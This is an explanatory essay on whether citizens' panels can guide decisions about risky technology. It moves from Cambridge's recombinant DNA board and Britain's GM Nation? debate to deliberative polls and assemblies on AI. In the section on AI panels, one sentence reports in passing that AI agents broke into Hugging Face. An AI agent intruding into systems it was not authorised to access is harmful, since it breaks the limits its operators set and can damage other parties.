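Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s, some biologists doing this work feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. They voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how to continue. Nearly all were scientists, though 16 journalists and four lawyers also attended. They agreed that most of the work could resume if each laboratory's precautions matched the danger. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines,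 which did not bind private companies.

That summer Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for some of the riskier experiments, and the city's mayor objected. After two public hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest of four containment levels. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council also created a nine-person review board. City officials picked its members, who included a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them did scientific research, though several worked in public health.

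The board spent roughly 100 hours on the subject and heard scientists on both sides. It recommended that research go ahead at the second-highest containment level under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board impressed both Matthew Meselson and George Wald, two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research. Wald, who opposed it, said the board had "exercised sober judgement".

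In February 1977 the council turned the recommendations into a law. It went further than the NIH by requiring that safety committees include laboratory technicians and that researchers' staff have safety training (National Library of Medicine). The research resumed after a delay of about seven months. No outbreak followed, and many of the scientists who had raised the alarm later decided they had exaggerated the danger. The biotechnology company Biogen moved to Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the world's main centres for the industry. Having Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nearby probably explains most of that, but the law evidently didn't drive companies away.

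The board was not a random sample, so its success is not evidence that any nine residents would have done as well. Its task was also easier because specialists had already sorted experiments by danger and written precautions for each level, so the members could accept, reject or add to a finished proposal. A panel on advanced AI would have no agreed containment levels to work from.

### GM Nation?

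In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" and promised to take the findings into account (*The origins of the debate*). A steering group of GM supporters, opponents and agnostics ran the debate on a budget of £500,000, according to New Statesman (2003). The organisers had fought to get the original budget doubled. Michael Meacher, an environment minister until that June, told the Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate".

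Anyone could attend the local meetings or fill in a form, and 36,557 forms came back. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reports that 54% said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, 2% would accept them in any circumstances, and 86% were not happy to eat GM food.

The organisers thought these people might be unusual, so they also recruited ten small groups of people who knew little about the controversy and had little involvement in it. Each group met twice, at the beginning and end of the debate (Open University).

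The recruited groups started out less hostile to GM crops than the people who came to the open meetings. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept that the crops might bring some benefits, for instance to medicine or to developing countries, but their doubts about growing them increased. The steering group concluded that concern rises as people engage with the subject. People at the open meetings filled in the form only once, so the forms could not show whether the discussion changed anybody's mind.

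An independent evaluation team commissioned a survey straight after the debate, and its results were quite different from the forms'. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) gives 36% against GM food, 13% in favour and about two in five neither for nor against. Opponents outnumbered supporters in both the survey and the forms, but the forms didn't show the large group who hadn't decided. The survey also found that 85% thought scientists knew too little about the long-term health effects for anyone to make a decision yet.

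In March 2004 the government rejected both a general ban and general approval. It refused two crops because field trials had shown that growing them harmed wildlife, and it approved one type of maize with conditions. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the maize three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents got most of what they wanted in practice, but it is hard to say how much the debate contributed, since ministers could point to the field trials.

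The Cambridge group recommended allowing the technology after studying the evidence, while people in Britain who studied the evidence grew warier of it. Together, these cases don't show that informed citizens tend to side with either the scientists or the protesters. The Cambridge board also had a specific question to answer, from a council that was ready to act on the answer, whereas GM Nation? asked a whole country for its views about a technology.

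### Panels on AI

The largest exercises on AI have been Stanford University's deliberative polls with technology companies. In October 2023, people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online for a weekend to discuss 38 proposals about chatbots. They answered surveys before and after the discussions, and a control group answered the same surveys without taking part in the discussions. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in all four countries became more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain.

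Participants also rated each proposal from 0 to 10. Compared with the control group, support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them fell by 1.1 points in Brazil (the largest shift), 0.6 in the United States and 0.5 in Spain. Support for allowing this when users know about it and can delete their history rose by 0.5 points in the United States, 0.6 in Brazil and 1.0 in Spain. People who had discussed the matter distinguished more sharply between using data with consent and using it without.

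Americans' views on most of the proposals hardly changed. Only four of the changes were statistically significant, and with that many proposals, about two would appear significant by chance. Chang and colleagues rightly reply that a view is still worth knowing if people hold it after a weekend of counterarguments, but an ordinary poll would have found nearly the same American views at a fraction of the cost.

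Self-selection also weakens the comparison. Of 968 Americans invited to the discussions, 393 took part and answered the final survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who only agree to answer a second questionnaire.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans write and vote on rules for an AI model's behaviour (Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*). Anthropic turned the popular rules into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas matched those in the company's own constitution. Anthropic trained a small model on each, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in tests and did about as well at mathematics and language. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to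 the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Participants voted without briefings or discussion, so the project tested public input more than deliberation.

The table lists the main exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries, 1,108 controls | Chatbots |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 in the United States | Principles for an AI model |
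| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 | Events around the Bletchley summit |
| Belgium's citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | AI policy in the EU |
| Stanford and Meta, October 2024 | Nearly 900 in five countries, 1,033 controls | AI agents |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 | AI governance |
| Stanford, October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado, 340 controls | Colorado's AI law |
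| Stanford and six companies, November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | AI agents |
| Snohomish County, Washington, spring 2026 | 29 | The county's own use of AI |
| EU citizens' panel, autumn 2026 | About 150 | Democracy, including AI |

The 2024 forum moved to India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). At the November 2025 forum, participants liked the idea of agents doing low-risk tasks but were wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *People Shaping AI*). They became more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Eight months after the forum, agents broke into Hugging Face. It is sensible to want to approve each step, but agents may work too fast for that, as METR's president later warned.

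Almost none of these panels considered the most capable systems. The Swiss assembly concentrated on privacy, transparency and human control (EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*). Britain's People's Panel came closest, because its members attended events held alongside the Bletchley summit and asked for an international body to govern AI. Nobody has yet asked a randomly chosen group, with several days and a range of experts to consult, when a company should have to stop training a model. The existing panels show that people can reason sensibly about the more familiar subject of products they might use.

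In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose a global citizens' assembly on that harder question. They think countries that trusted each other could slow down together, as in Grace's game. Outside evaluators could check what the companies do, but evaluators the companies bring in cannot reassure a foreign government. Landemore and Tang therefore want the assembly to be a witness that all sides can trust, representative of humanity and independent of governments and AI developers. That independence would be hard to arrange in China, where organisers could hardly recruit a random sample without the government's help.

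### Too small or too slow?

An assembly of 40 people cannot represent a country the way a survey does. If it splits evenly, the population could easily be split 65 to 35, even if everyone invited took part. Many people refuse, and Switzerland's organisers started with 7,000 random addresses (EPFL AI Center).

Size matters less if the panel's job is to find out which arguments stand up to questioning, because variety among members matters more for that than their number. Larger exercises are also possible, and an earlier Stanford deliberative poll about virtual worlds included more than 6,300 people in 32 countries (Stanford CDDRL).

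Speed is the more serious problem for advanced AI, which can change a lot while a panel is meeting. A South Korean case from 2017 suggests a realistic timetable. President Moon Jae-in had promised during his campaign to stop building two nuclear reactors that were already under construction. His government put the decision to a deliberative poll, which took about three months. Before it began, 37% of the 471 panel members wanted construction to resume, 28% wanted it to stop and 36% were undecided. At the end, 59.5% wanted it to resume and 40.5% wanted it to stop. Among those who had taken a side at the start, 57% already favoured resuming, so the discussions mostly helped undecided people to choose and did little to change the balance between the two sides.

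*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the Korean poll with AI agents. The researchers built the agents from real panel members' survey records and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents matched neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

Talking to a chatbot isn't a full substitute for a deliberative poll either. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans hold conversations with AI models, mostly about policies from four earlier deliberative polls. The conversations lasted about ten minutes and moved opinions in broadly the same directions as the polls had. But the polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.3 points on a 0–10 scale, and the conversations did not. Meeting people from the other party may explain the narrowing. The narrowing was small, but it is evidence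 against the fear that involving the public must polarise an issue.

Governments could also consult people before a decision becomes urgent. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, so that they can act quickly within those limits. In 2026 researchers at the University of Edinburgh recommended a permanent British assembly on AI (*Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). A permanent assembly would avoid the months it takes to set up a new one, though its members would still need time to learn about each new system.

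Landemore concedes part of the objection in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She writes that a worldwide process of in-person meetings would be right if there were a few years to spare, but that there may not be that much time.

### Do the organisers decide the answer?

Members of a public panel learn much of what they know about a technology from a briefing that somebody else wrote. A panel on advanced AI would probably reach a different conclusion if its briefing gave one expert's 1% estimate of the risk of catastrophe than if it gave another expert's 50%.

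Stanford asks outsiders to check its briefing materials. An advisory committee vetted them for the 2023 forum, and the reviewers for the 2025 forum included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. In small groups, participants also agree on questions for the experts, so they can raise matters the briefing left out.

Reviewers can correct a biased paragraph, but they have less influence over which questions the panel gets, so even a fairly run discussion can leave out what worries people most. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and the proposals were about how products like its own should behave. Participants could say that chatbots should not pretend to be human, but they had no proposal to vote for that would have companies stop building more powerful ones.

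Organisers could test how much the briefing matters by splitting a panel at random and giving one half materials written by AI developers and the other half materials written by their critics. If both halves' opinions shifted in the same direction, the briefing would be very unlikely to be the cause. It would also help to let opponents of the sponsor write some of the questions. GM Nation? similarly had both sides on its steering group.

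### Do governments ignore the advice?

Belgium's panel reported in spring 2024, after the European Parliament had already approved the AI Act, so it could influence how officials applied the law but not its content. The EU's panel on democracy delivered 23 recommendations in November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the European Commission said these would "inform" its work, which commits it to very little. Companies don't have to follow the public's recommendations either. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what participants wanted but mentions no product that Meta changed as a result.

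In Stanford's poll of October 2025, citizens discussed Colorado's AI act, which regulates automated decisions on matters such as jobs and housing (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). Politicians were preparing to weaken the act at the time. The recommendations for revising it came from a policy task force rather than from the poll (Birkeland (2026), in *AI policy group makes recommendations*). The new version, which takes effect in January 2027, covers fewer systems and drops many of the original duties, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

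Governments do sometimes follow the advice. Cambridge's council enacted its board's proposals. Moon accepted the Korean panel's verdict even though it contradicted his campaign promise, and construction resumed. In Taiwan, Tang's ministry held an online deliberation with several hundred citizens in March 2024 on using AI against false information (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*). Scammers were then using faked videos of celebrities in advertisements, and that July the legislature passed a law requiring online platforms to verify who was paying for their advertisements. Fraud was already a major public grievance there, so the deliberation may have affected the details of the law more than its passage.

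In all three places, the authority that asked for advice had a decision to make soon and could act on it. Snohomish County's assembly has the same advantage because its 29 residents, who spent about 40 hours on the task, were writing rules for the county's own use of AI (Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*). Most of the other AI panels advised someone who hadn't promised to act, or whose decision was years away.

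Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that consulting people could rebuild trust in the institutions that govern AI. Consultation could also reduce trust if people give up three weekends and never hear what happened to their proposals. But governments have a fair reason not to commit in advance to adopting a panel's proposals, because nobody elected the panel and voters cannot remove its members. A law could instead require the responsible minister or agency to answer each recommendation in writing within, say, 90 days, and to give reasons for any it rejects.
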